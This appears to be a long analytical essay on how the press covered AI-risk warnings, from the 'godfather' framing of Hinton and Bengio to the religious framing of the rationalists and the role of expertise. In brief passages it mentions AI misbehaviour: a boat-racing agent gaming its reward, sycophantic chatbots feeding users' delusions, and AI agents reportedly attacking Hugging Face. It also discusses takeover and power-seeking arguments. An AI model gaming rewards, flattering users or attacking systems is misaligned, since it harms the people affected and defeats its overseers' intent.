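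The nickname "godfather" probably lasted because reporters could use one word to introduce both Hinton's expertise and his guilty conscience. Even a reader who has never heard of backpropagation can understand that he is an authority on AI and bears some responsibility for it, as a godparent does for a child.

### Bengio and the word "lost"

Much the same story appeared about Bengio four weeks after Hinton's. On 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction, the BBC published an interview with him under the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work".

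Pringle's article, published the same day, quotes the interview, in which Bengio called the situation emotionally challenging for people inside the field and added, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". Her headline turned this into "regrets over his life's work". Landymore used even stronger wording in *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret* and added the joke "Godfather Part II". The newsletter item *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* opened with the claim that "another prominent AI pioneer" had expressed regret over his life's work. The word "another" shows that editors were fitting Bengio to the story they had just run about Hinton's regret.

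That August, Bengio disputed the headline in a post on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. "This is a statement I never made", he wrote. He remembered saying that the situation was hard for people who, like him, had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for humanity. He did not mention the sentence with "lost" in it, which two outlets quoted from the BBC interview, so he may well have said it. His complaint is still fair, because the words "over life's work" were the BBC's. He was asking whether he should continue his research programme, but the headline implied that he despaired of everything he had done.

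Bengio's own account of how he changed his mind gives much more of his reasoning than the news stories did. He had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and followed its argument about losing control of superhuman machines, but he expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. This surprised him because he had spent years trying to invent the new methods he assumed better reasoning would require. If scale could achieve so much, he thought, human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

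A critic could dispute several of these steps, for example by denying that GPT-4 really reasoned, but would find it much harder to dispute that Bengio felt lost. The emotional version of the story made him sympathetic but gave readers less to assess.

Pringle gave some space to Bengio's proposals that governments register and audit companies building powerful AI, and require ethical training and some form of certification for the people working on it. She also mentioned that he had advised Microsoft and worked with IBM. She began by saying that all three "godfathers" were warning the industry, but ended with several paragraphs on LeCun's opposing view. He saw no point in regulating research, and in a 2019 article he had argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave primates that drive, he wrote, and intelligence does not produce it any more than horns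 do.

LeCun's point counts against the idea that clever machines will want power for its own sake, but it doesn't answer the argument Hinton and Bengio rely on, that a machine will seek power because power helps with whatever goal it has. Still, Pringle's readers saw a Turing laureate reject the fear itself, which few readers of the other early stories did.

Later introductions of Bengio gave more attention to his credentials. The presenter of an ACM podcast listed his Turing Award, his professorship, his Royal Society fellowship and his rank as the most cited computer scientist. The Next Web put his citation record in its headline when it reported his extinction warning in October 2025. The World Economic Forum's *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* kept the nickname and opened with his experiments using ChatGPT in early 2023, so the change of mind had become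 part of his biography, as the resignation had for Hinton.

### From "60 Minutes" to the Nobel Prize

In 2023 Hinton told the CBS programme "60 Minutes" that he could not see "a path that guarantees safety". This careful remark does not rule out that safety is likely, and Hinton's usual estimate of the risk, 10 to 20 per cent, implies that he thinks it is.

Fortune (2024) quoted the remark when Hinton won the Nobel Prize, in an article that compared him with Oppenheimer, Albert Einstein and Alfred Nobel, who invented dynamite and worried about his legacy. In Metz's story, Hinton had quoted Oppenheimer to explain why he went ahead with dangerous work, but Fortune presented him as one of several great men tormented by what they had made. This comparison assumes that AI could do as much harm as Oppenheimer's bombs, which had already destroyed two cities, and Hinton's critics doubt that it could.

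In his post, Bengio uses the nuclear physicists to better effect, as an example of how to treat an uncertain risk rather than of guilt. He recalls that in 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance that a chain reaction was possible. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play this down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argued that scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but that decision-makers must sometimes act on a possibility they cannot prove.

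Institutions that were celebrating Hinton did not press him. The University of Toronto's *In his words* presented his October 2024 press conference as encouragement to support curiosity-driven research, follow one's convictions and direct technology towards good uses. In the Nobel interview two months later, the interviewer asked "How much time do we have before AI outsmarts us?", which presupposes that it will. Hinton gave a 50 per cent chance of AI becoming smarter than people within 5 to 20 years.

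Hinton described himself more candidly than many of the people who introduced him did. He told the interviewer that he did not "do physics" and was really a psychologist trying to understand the brain. He called anybody certain that AI will be fine "crazy", and anybody certain that it will take over "crazy too", and he repeated this view in Vienna in 2026. Asked what he would have done differently, he said he wished he had worried about the existential threat sooner, a narrower regret than the one in the 2023 headlines. He also raised the subject of bias unprompted, which partly answered the critics in the Associated Press story. He was less worried about bias than other people were, because engineers can hold an AI system fixed and measure how much it discriminates, whereas people behave differently when they know somebody is measuring them.

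Deference took another form in April 2025, when CBS News reported Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub that might kill its owner when it grew up. Nolan (2025) put the comparison in her Fortune headline, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. CBS supported Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent by noting that Pichai, Musk and OpenAI's head Sam Altman had expressed similar worries, but their agreement does not explain why any of them believe it. In the same report, Hinton accused their companies of putting profit before safety.

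### The Guardian interview of November 2026

In November 2026 Hinton spoke to the Guardian ahead of a documentary, *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, in which he appears with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the Romanian site Știrile ProTV, he said he did not consider himself a doomer and that AI could bring a "wonderful future". He told the filmmakers that his reputation made him a spokesman and that he felt a duty to use it for the cause.

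Hinton is a doomer in the looser sense of the word. 444 defined it for its readers as somebody who thinks AI is bound to wipe out humanity, and Hinton plainly does not think that.

Hinton also told the Guardian that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". Tom's Guide cut the first four words from its headline, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, which turned a possibility into a definite judgment, as Fortune had done with his partial regret in 2023. TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off'* kept the whole sentence but added that Hinton was "saying what we've all been thinking", which went beyond deference to agreement.

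He compared that summer's attack on Hugging Face with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and predicted a "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027. His two examples were a large power cut caused by an AI-assisted cyberattack and a financial system frozen for a week. He thought the world would recover from either, and that such an event might finally make world leaders, "except Trump", pay attention. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) presented one of his examples, the power cut, as the forecast itself.

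Știrile ProTV also reported that Hinton had formulated the concept of the neural network in the 1970s. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of artificial neurons in 1943, before Hinton was born, and even Metz had written only that Hinton "embraced" the idea. A nickname like "godfather" makes it easy to credit him with other people's work by mistake.

Hinton accused Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of understanding the risks and not caring, because they would "rather have the money". Tom's Guide printed the accusation without a reply. Știrile ProTV also included Altman's statement from September that the world should trust his company to do the right thing, and reported the argument that regulation could put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

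### Stories that pressed them

A few weeks earlier, in another Guardian interview, Hinton had answered Jensen Huang's charge that all his predictions had been wrong. Constantin reported him saying that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that people had dismissed rogue AI agents talking to one another as science fiction until it happened. His "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027 is fairly specific, so critics will be able to hold him to it. Constantin began with Hinton but quoted Huang's attack directly, so her readers could judge the exchange.

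Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him whether the worst scenarios were over the top, and he replied that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, had already encouraged readers to take him seriously. People love to call him a doomer, she wrote, "but why wouldn't you listen to a man" who had devoted his life to the science of AI? The obvious objection is that LeCun has also devoted his life to it and disagrees.

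In the same article, Kennedy calls Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, "Doomer Dario", "infamous for his dire prognostications", although his warnings about bioweapons and superintelligence resemble Hinton's. She had some reason to treat the two men differently, since Amodei's company had just sold shares to the public and Hinton has no product to sell. But whether someone profits from AI has no bearing on whether he is a doomer, and she used the word only for Amodei.

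The reporter who writes the newsletter Obsolete applied the word "doomer" to Hinton and Bengio. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, published in the newsletter, introduces an article for MIT Technology Review based on interviews with both men, Russell, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It begins, "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer", and describes doomers as a "small but influential community" of researchers, scientists and policy experts. The writer took their worries seriously and meant no insult, but still presented Hinton and Bengio as members of a group with a shared belief, which is how reporters more often describe the rationalists.

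## How stories about the rationalists as a sect were written

Reporters who wrote about the rationalists had a whole community to describe, including its houses, customs, favourite books and recruits. Two of the main feature articles describe how one recruit, the AI researcher Sonia Joseph, joined.

Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession* (March 2023) begins with Joseph at 14, reading *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction in which Harry tests his teachers' spells by experiment. Joseph, who felt out of place at her school in Massachusetts, read it four times. She looked up Yudkowsky's other writing, found his warnings about AI, and became interested in effective altruism. In 2019 she moved to the Bay Area, where many of the people she met worked together, invested in one another's companies, lived in communal houses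 and socialised mainly with each other, sometimes in "a web of polyamorous relationships".

In August 2025 Cade Metz, who had first reported Hinton's resignation, wrote about Joseph again in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025). By then she was at McGill University and Meta, and had spent a summer on a training programme for AI safety researchers at Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference centre in Berkeley. She told Metz that the Harry Potter story "attracts outsiders", such as a gay teenager in Kansas who gets no support from religion.

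Both reporters told her life story as a conversion, in which a lonely teenager finds a book, then its author, then a community with a mission to save the world. Within three paragraphs, Businessweek's reporter had mentioned the fan fiction, an "intellectual godfather", the communal houses, the polyamory and the possible end of humanity. Later reporters added the community's jargon. Metz explained that one of Lighthaven's buildings is called Eigenspace, after "an esoteric mathematical concept", and that a "light cone" is the volume of future events a person can influence.

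These details don't show whether AI is dangerous, but the shared houses do affect how much weight readers should give to the number of believers. A hundred people who reach a conclusion separately are better evidence for it than a hundred who live and work together. Businessweek's editors went further, describing a subculture "full of opportunism, money, messiah complexes—and alleged abuse" beneath the headline. Reporters can investigate abuse whatever they think of AI, but the phrase "messiah complexes" assumes that the advocates are wrong about the danger, since trying to save everybody is delusional only if everybody is safe.

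### Where the religious words came from

The best-known use of the word "cult" came in June 2023, three months after Businessweek's feature, in a 7,000-word essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. The Center for AI Safety had released its statement on extinction a week earlier.

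Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, divided the people calling for regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The terms come from an old explanation of why America banned alcohol, in which Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal drink. In his account of AI, the Baptists are sincere believers in the danger and the Bootleggers are executives who hope regulation will protect them from competition. He called the believers a cult with a "full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs", and Silicon Republic quoted the passage in *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults*. Andreessen acknowledged that the cult had attracted "some actual industry experts". Taken literally, that phrase includes Hinton and Bengio, who had just signed the statement, but few reporters described them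 as cultists.

In the version of the essay that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published, he also reasonably asked what hypothesis the believers were testing and what would prove it false. He complained that they mostly answered "You can't prove it won't happen!", and said their position was so extreme that he would question their motives, which he normally avoided doing. His own motives were open to question too, since venture capitalists gain when people are optimistic about new technology.

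A second source was also hostile to Andreessen's side. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, followers of the first four hope technology will take people beyond the limits of their bodies or their planet. Longtermists give great weight to the interests of people not yet born. Webworm's *Silicon Valley Has a God Problem* introduces the acronym as a summary of Silicon Valley's "new religion".

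The critique covers both people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it. A related Truthdig essay, *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, helps to explain why. It distinguishes the belief that digital minds will replace us from the belief that they should. In the essay's account, Larry Page of Google welcomes digital life as the next step in evolution. Yudkowsky expects something similar if companies carry on, and is horrified by it.

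Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had noticed the resemblance in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, though he wrote mainly about optimists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hoped to escape death by moving their minds into machines. Sigal Samuel made a similar comparison in a 2023 Vox article, quoted in Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023), writing that technologists describe advanced AI as guaranteeing salvation if it goes well and doom if it goes badly. By 2026 the term "techno-religion" had reached academic writing, and The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) called its emergence counterintuitive because sociologists tend to set religion and technology apart.

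In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, one writer argued that the AI apocalypse is "no different than the ones of yesteryears", so the warnings are of less concern to policymakers and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties. The resemblance to older prophecies is a reason for suspicion, because people may accept a familiar story on weak evidence. But nuclear war also resembles older visions of the end of the world, and governments are right to plan for it.

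Some of the vocabulary in these stories came from the rationalists themselves. Yudkowsky discussed whether humanism was a substitute for religion in a 2008 essay. Every December, hundreds of people celebrate a "Secular Solstice" with songs and stories. In 2005 Zack Davis, a 17-year-old who later became a rationalist blogger, wrote in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were "a lot like religious stories of salvation", only more plausible. Metz reminded him of it twenty years later. Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, told Metz that Yudkowsky plays up to the image of a wise old wizard who sends young heroes on a quest. Inside the community these are jokes or considered comparisons, but they may sound like revelations when an outsider repeats them.

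### The New Yorker at dinner

*O.K., Doomer* (Marantz, 2024) included nearly all the same elements and still explained what people were arguing about. The magazine published it in March 2024, with the online title *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*. Marantz spent evenings at the Berkeley apartment of Katja Grace, who leads a research group that grew out of MIRI, and interviewed Yudkowsky, Bengio and several of their opponents. He described a Friday dinner at a group house where the residents had invented secular rituals to replace Sabbath prayers, and several guests cuddled afterwards "in various permutations".

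He also shows that people who share houses and friends do not share a single set of beliefs about AI. At Grace's table, a cryptographer named Paul Crowley sums up the worry by saying that we are building machines that might become vastly smarter than us, and that this seems dangerous. Another guest asks whether intelligence by itself is dangerous, and Grace observes that mice manage perfectly well alongside elephants. Crowley puts the chance of doom well above 80 per cent, while Grace will say only that hers is between 10 and 90.

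Marantz also illustrated the alignment problem with an experiment. In 2016 OpenAI's researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming this would lead it to finish the race. Instead, it kept circling in a lagoon where it could collect points, even though it repeatedly caught fire and hit other boats. The example shows what a badly specified goal looks like in practice, but it does not show that a future AI would kill anybody.

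Marantz used religious language about both sides. He called Hinton and Bengio "evangelical decelerationists". Their opponents, the "effective accelerationists", want AI developed as fast as possible, and one of their leaders called himself a messenger of "the thermodynamic God". When the movement dropped a founder who had mocked this slogan, Marantz wrote that it had "excommunicated" him. Andreessen, who had accused others of belonging to a cult, later published a list of "patron saints of techno-optimism".

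Marantz did not claim to know who was right. He wrote that the doomers' scene "may or may not be a delusional bubble". At another dinner, Grace said that AI might at best be like the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator whose danger to the planet was vastly overblown, or it might be like nuclear weapons, whose dangers are real but so far containable. Marantz added that the warnings were "quite possibly wrong", then asked whether readers would bet their lives on that. Covarrubias (2024), in *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Marantz's article "honest, balanced, and even funny". Crowley was less happy with it, mainly because it dealt more with the people than with their ideas.

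### One reporter, two stories

Critics of the AI-risk movement noticed early that journalists were using two kinds of character. Fast Company Middle East's *Will AI wipe out humanity?*, from 2023, mentions the "hero scientist Geoffrey Hinton" and the "writer-turned-prophet Eliezer Yudkowsky". Its writer distrusted both stories and thought they spread because they were dramatic. Metz wrote a story of each kind for the same newspaper, so his articles allow a closer comparison.

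| | Metz on Hinton, May 2023 | The New York Times on the rationalists, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Hinton is "an artificial intelligence pioneer" | An old hotel "has become a temple" |
| Access | A long interview in Hinton's dining room | Interviews with members and observers; the head of Lighthaven refused a tour |
| Founding work | The 2012 neural network, with a sentence on how such networks learn | Yudkowsky's blog posts, the Sequences: "part tutorial, part entertainment, part mystic journey" |
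| Why AI is dangerous | Systems learn unexpected behaviour, people let them run their own code, and rivals will not stop | No reasons given |
| Outside opinion | One sentence about unnamed experts who call the threat hypothetical | An anthropologist, a theologian and a university chaplain, all named |
| Money | Google paid $44 million for Hinton's company | Rich donors gave hundreds of millions; the largest included a man later convicted of fraud |
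| The atomic bomb | Hinton used to quote Oppenheimer on "technically sweet" problems | Joseph says AI safety appeals to scientists as the Manhattan Project did |
| Word for the worry | "Doomsayer", once | "Near-religious concerns" |

Some of these differences have innocent explanations. The Hinton article reported one man's resignation, while the article on the rationalists described a movement. Metz had good reason to cover that movement because its ideas had influenced the founders of several AI companies, and board members with ties to it had briefly removed Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023. He acknowledged that the rationalists were discussing the danger years before ChatGPT. A feature about them could hardly leave out their meeting place or their donors.

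The feature explains why people enjoy going to Lighthaven, but it could also have explained why they think AI might kill them. Metz came closest with Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which an all-powerful AI punishes everyone who did not help create it. The usual argument about AI risk involves a machine whose goals conflict with ours, not one that takes revenge.

The outside experts Metz quoted were the wrong people to ask whether the danger from AI is real. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told him that religion is "text and story and ritual" and that all of it applied to the rationalists. Greg Epstein, the Harvard chaplain, said cultish religions get people to ignore present problems and concentrate on "some fantastical future". Delio could judge whether the weekly readings of Yudkowsky's posts resemble Bible study. Epstein's remark depends on whether the danger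 is fantastical, and Metz quoted no AI researcher on that question.

Epstein did not mean the comparison with religion simply as an insult. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he says he trained as secular humanist clergy to minister to atheists much as priests minister to believers.

On 12 August 2025, eight days after the feature appeared, Davis questioned Metz about it on the record, and published the transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting*. Davis began with the clause "Whether they are right or wrong in their near-religious concerns about A.I.", and pointed out that Metz could have deleted "near-religious" without losing any information. The adjective suggests an answer to the question of who is right, which the rest of the clause leaves open.

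Metz replied that members of the community "use stronger language" and that he had to explain matters to lay readers. He said nobody knows how to get from today's technology to a machine that destroys humanity, so believing it will happen is "a leap of faith". Davis answered that an uncertain argument is not the same as faith. He cited METR, a research group that had found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. Metz said that trends sometimes stop, and that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down. (The trend continued, and in January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.) Davis said he would have been delighted to see those objections in the article.

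Davis then asked about Hinton, saying that Hinton's own impression was that the threat was above 50 per cent, much higher than the figure he usually gives in public. Hinton plainly did not get this idea from Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz told Davis to reread the 2023 story, saying "I push back on so much of what he says", and also mentioned a podcast episode. The only pushback in the printed story is one sentence saying that "many other experts, including many of his students and colleagues", consider the threat hypothetical. The San Juan Daily Star cut that sentence from its shortened reprint, *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023).

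Metz's stated standard would have counted equally against Hinton. In the 2023 story, Hinton extrapolated from a trend when he advised projecting the last five years' progress forwards. Metz later told Davis that this kind of reasoning could fail, but in 2023 he reported Hinton's advice without comment.

Metz is writing a book about the rationalists, and Davis gave him a better objection to the religious comparison in an email later published in Davis (2025). Davis argued that Kurzweil's promises of immortality look much more like religion than Yudkowsky's essays do, yet Yudkowsky inspired a community that influenced AI companies. He thought the essays succeeded because people trained in science found the reasoning credible. If he is right, the religious comparison leaves out what Metz wanted to explain. Vassar, who met Metz and Davis that October, was less flattering about Yudkowsky. He thought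 Yudkowsky's fame had grown faster than his record of correct predictions because demand for apocalyptic warnings had risen.

Readers may also have understood "near-religious" differently. One LessWrong commenter noted that rationalists take it to mean "not based on evidence", while many of the newspaper's readers are religious and would not hear it mainly as an insult. One reader's summary, posted online under the feature's title, *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), attributes to Metz a description of "a cult-like group" that believes AI will become a kind of god, though Metz had quoted Epstein on cults and had not called the rationalists one himself.

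Metz has also applied the religious theme beyond people who fear AI. New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) quotes his May 2026 article on how AI developers dismissed warnings from Pope Leo. In that article, the co-founder of a San Francisco "hacker house" says he has met a generation of scientists who abandoned traditional religion for technology. A few weeks after Metz's earlier feature, AP News' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* (2025) also collected examples from leading figures in the field.

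### The profile and the worldview

The New York Times published another article about Yudkowsky, the rationalists' founder, on 12 September 2025, less than six weeks after Metz's feature. Headlined "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down", it calls him "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher" and rationalism a movement "or a religion, depending on whom you ask". It also covers his erotic fiction and the former "rabbinical length" of his beard. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted the article as *DoomsdAI*.

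But the reporter had met Yudkowsky several times over some months, and let him explain his views that greater intelligence need not make a machine kinder, that a machine pursuing almost any goal might adopt harmful means, and that AI might improve very suddenly. The reporter asked whether research into the inner workings of AI models had improved the prospects of controlling them. Yudkowsky replied that nobody asks a physicist whether recent discoveries have changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. When the reporter asked whether he should worry about present harms, he said it would have been absurd to tell Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, to spend his time on workers poisoned by radium paint. Bengio also cited Szilard as a scientist who took an uncertain danger seriously. Yudkowsky's answer about research was the weaker of the two, because the danger of superintelligence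 is much less well established than gravity.

The reporter openly disagreed with him, putting the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent and calling a worldwide ban unattainable, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares perhaps deserved "some credit for putting their cards on the table". This is also a judgement, and harsh in places, but readers can see the reasons for it. One of those reasons, that there were "no clear signs of impending doom", is less convincing now because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face ten months later.

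The profile opens with Yudkowsky telling the reporter, at their first meeting, that there was a 99.5 per cent chance that AI would kill him or her. Near the end, it quotes a later conversation in which he complained that people were trading probabilities of doom as they once traded astrological signs, and said, "Stop making up these numbers."

Samuel also wrote Vox's article of the same month, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. It uses little of the sect vocabulary apart from "acolytes" and gives the book's argument several paragraphs. To illustrate the book's point that companies "grow" systems they do not understand, Samuel cited chatbots that have encouraged some users' delusions. No one trained them to do this, and they continued even after companies tried to make them less flattering.

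Samuel, who trained in philosophy, treated each camp's worldview as a set of assumptions, evidence, predictions and values, and proposed to examine both piece by piece. "Worldview" is a better word than "religion" for that purpose because it invites readers to look for the faulty part. But the headline is wrong that the doomers aren't making an argument, since the article explains their argument at length.

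### The reviews of the book

Some reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assessed its co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky himself. In the New Statesman article *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) wrote that Yudkowsky had spent two decades influencing powerful people "through blogging and fanfiction". The subheading attributes his fears to confusion between "a very human obsession with death" and the modern dread of a "techno-deity". Even if this account of his psychology is correct, the book could still be right.

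Torres's Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), was more hostile and also more relevant. Torres described Yudkowsky as "prophesying" and Soares as his "fellow apocalypticist", but also listed failed forecasts. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence in 2021, a date he soon changed to 2025. He also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010, and his own institute to build a superintelligence by about the same year. These failures matter to anyone deciding how far to trust a near-certain forecast. However, Yudkowsky was 16 or 17 in 1996, and his hope of building a superintelligence himself dates from before he changed his mind about the danger.

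Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, also disputed the argument without using the word "cult". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complained that the book offers parables in place of evidence. Almost every chapter opens with an allegory or is a piece of fiction, and one of the book's three parts is a story about an imaginary AI called Sable. Like Andreessen, they wanted a claim they could test, but they did not rely on a theory about the believers' state of mind, as he did.

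Labels nevertheless spread more readily than arguments. A reviewer for Lawfare, a site about law and security, repeated the New York Times' "prophet of doom" before describing the book as an ambitious attempt to reach a broad audience. A few months earlier, in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, published on the same site, Farrell (2025) called Yudkowsky "an AI guru who Sam Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize". Altman had actually posted in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate advanced AI and might "at some point" deserve the peace prize for it. Marantz had reported that people disagreed over whether this was praise or mockery, since Yudkowsky regards accelerating AI as about the worst thing a person can do.

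Several reviewers were respectful. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treated the book's correctness as the only question that mattered. Another review, which Currier (2025) reproduced on a blog, granted that Yudkowsky's 99 per cent might reflect "hysterical monomania, or an especially thorough engagement with the problem". The reviewer cited a survey in which the median estimate was 9 per cent among people who had thought a lot about the risk and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it. That is some evidence that thinking about the risk increases concern, although 9 per cent is far below 99. The reviewer concluded that everyone interested in the future had "a duty to read" the book.

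Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had been sceptical while Yudkowsky was, as he put it, "shouting in the wilderness". In a post named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he admitted that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had and told his readers to start by reading them. He was about to debate Soares at a conference at Lighthaven, so he was not a distant observer. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that academics and officials prefer "normal clean-shaven interlocutors who don't emit spittle whenever they talk". The joke reflected a real dispute between cautious campaigners, who wanted to keep the trust of such people, and MIRI, which thought the public was tired of careful phrasing and would respond to a plain warning.

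Yudkowsky had other respectable platforms. TIME published his call for a worldwide ban in 2023 and profiled him later that year, and he gave a TED talk. Like Hinton, he was also called a godfather. Businessweek described him as an intellectual godfather in March 2023, before Hinton resigned, and in 2026 Singal called him the godfather of the "doomer" camp. But Hinton was called the godfather of the technology, which implied that he understood it, while Yudkowsky's label linked him to the people who feared it and implied only that he had followers.

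## What scientific credentials bought, and where they failed

Hinton's nickname implied that he understood AI, and his prizes seemed to confirm it. But the prize committees had honoured inventions, while the public wanted to know about the future. Broadcasters moved easily from his inventions to his predictions. In January 2025 Meghna Chakrabarti, who presents a discussion programme on the Boston public radio station WBUR, proposed to talk about Hinton's research before discussing the end of humanity. She said this would help people take his predictions "with much greater seriousness" (*The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong*, 2025). Hinton then described how a network learns by changing the strength of its connections. His explanation clarified what kind of machine he was worried about, but did not yet address whether it would turn on us.

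Aldred's *New Hinton Interview* transcribes another broadcast from early 2025. The interviewer wondered what would happen to jobs and whether robots might slip out of human control, and said there was "only one obvious person to go to first". An economist would have been a better choice for the question about jobs. Hinton has joked about his own reputation, telling a New York audience, according to Lichtenberg, that the odds of "a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science" winning the physics prize were perhaps one in two million.

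### How reputation travels

In 1968 the American sociologist Robert Merton described part of this process, which he called the Matthew effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have plenty. Drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, he argued that when a famous scientist and an unknown one do comparable work, the famous one gets most of the credit. This is unfair to the unknown scientist, but Merton thought it could also help science. Researchers cannot read everything, but they will read a paper with a famous name on it, so a good idea spreads sooner.

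Hinton's warning had both effects. In the broadcast that Aldred transcribed, he made the argument about instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom had published years earlier. A moment later he recalled that only "a few crazy people" had once believed in neural networks, and the interviewer told him he was "one of the crazy people proved right". Events had proved him right about neural networks, but a listener could easily have thought the compliment also applied to his warning about AI takeover. Still, many listeners would never have heard the argument from Omohundro.

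In 1983 another sociologist, Thomas Gieryn, used the term "boundary-work" for the ways people draw the line between science and non-science. He noticed that they draw it in different places depending on whom they want to keep out. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, stressed science's usefulness when comparing it with religion, and its pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when comparing it with engineering.

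In 2009 a reviewer rejected a paper by Bengio because it was about neural networks and so did not belong at a machine-learning conference, according to Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper that retold Hinton's October 2026 interview with the Guardian. By 2023 neural networks were central to the field, but the editors of *Nature* put the fear of extinction outside serious science, contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks". A week later the Washington Post quoted critics who thought such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". The religious vocabulary that reporters used about the rationalists is also boundary-work, and it can be applied to laureates when the target is the claim itself.

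The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price quoted both articles. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he replied that the worried scientists "are not fringe figures" and pointed out that Stuart Russell had given the BBC's Reith Lectures. This was also boundary-work, because it drew the line around distinguished people, but Price had a better argument too, one that does not depend on such honours.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, asked how to tell whose opinion should count on a technical matter. People with what they call contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise can only discuss it competently with specialists. Collins acquired the second kind by spending years among physicists searching for gravitational waves. Referred expertise is experience from one field that helps someone judge another, as when a physicist who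 has run one large project takes over a different one.

By these definitions, Hinton has contributory expertise in neural networks, but at most the other two kinds on hospitals, labour markets or international politics. Yudkowsky has not built any of the important systems, but he has spent much longer than Hinton thinking about how a superintelligence might behave. It is hard to say whether that amounts to contributory expertise, because people normally prove such expertise by succeeding at something, and nobody has yet tried to control a superintelligence.

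### The case for trusting the inventor

People who defer to Hinton can reasonably say that he knows how AI systems work and that he is unlikely to be exaggerating for his own benefit, since he is warning against his life's work.

Price supports the first reason with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, knew that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers of a catastrophe six months before the launch. On the freezing night before it, he and his colleagues argued for hours against launching. Thiokol's managers agreed at first but gave way when NASA officials objected, and seven people died. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was about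 one in 100.

The parallel supports listening to engineers, but Price is careful not to push it too far. Boisjoly had helped design the system whose failure he predicted and had data on how its seals behaved, whereas the machine Hinton fears does not exist yet, though people may one day build it using the method he helped invent.

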